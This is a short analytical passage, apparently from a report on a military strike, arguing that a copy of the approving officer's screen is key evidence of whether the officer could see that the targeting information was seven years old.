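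The most useful evidence about the strike itself may be a copy of the screen that the approving officer saw. If the screen showed that the information was seven years old, the officer had a clear reason to ask for a new photograph. The officer had much less reason to doubt the target if the screen showed only a military label and a recommendation to attack.
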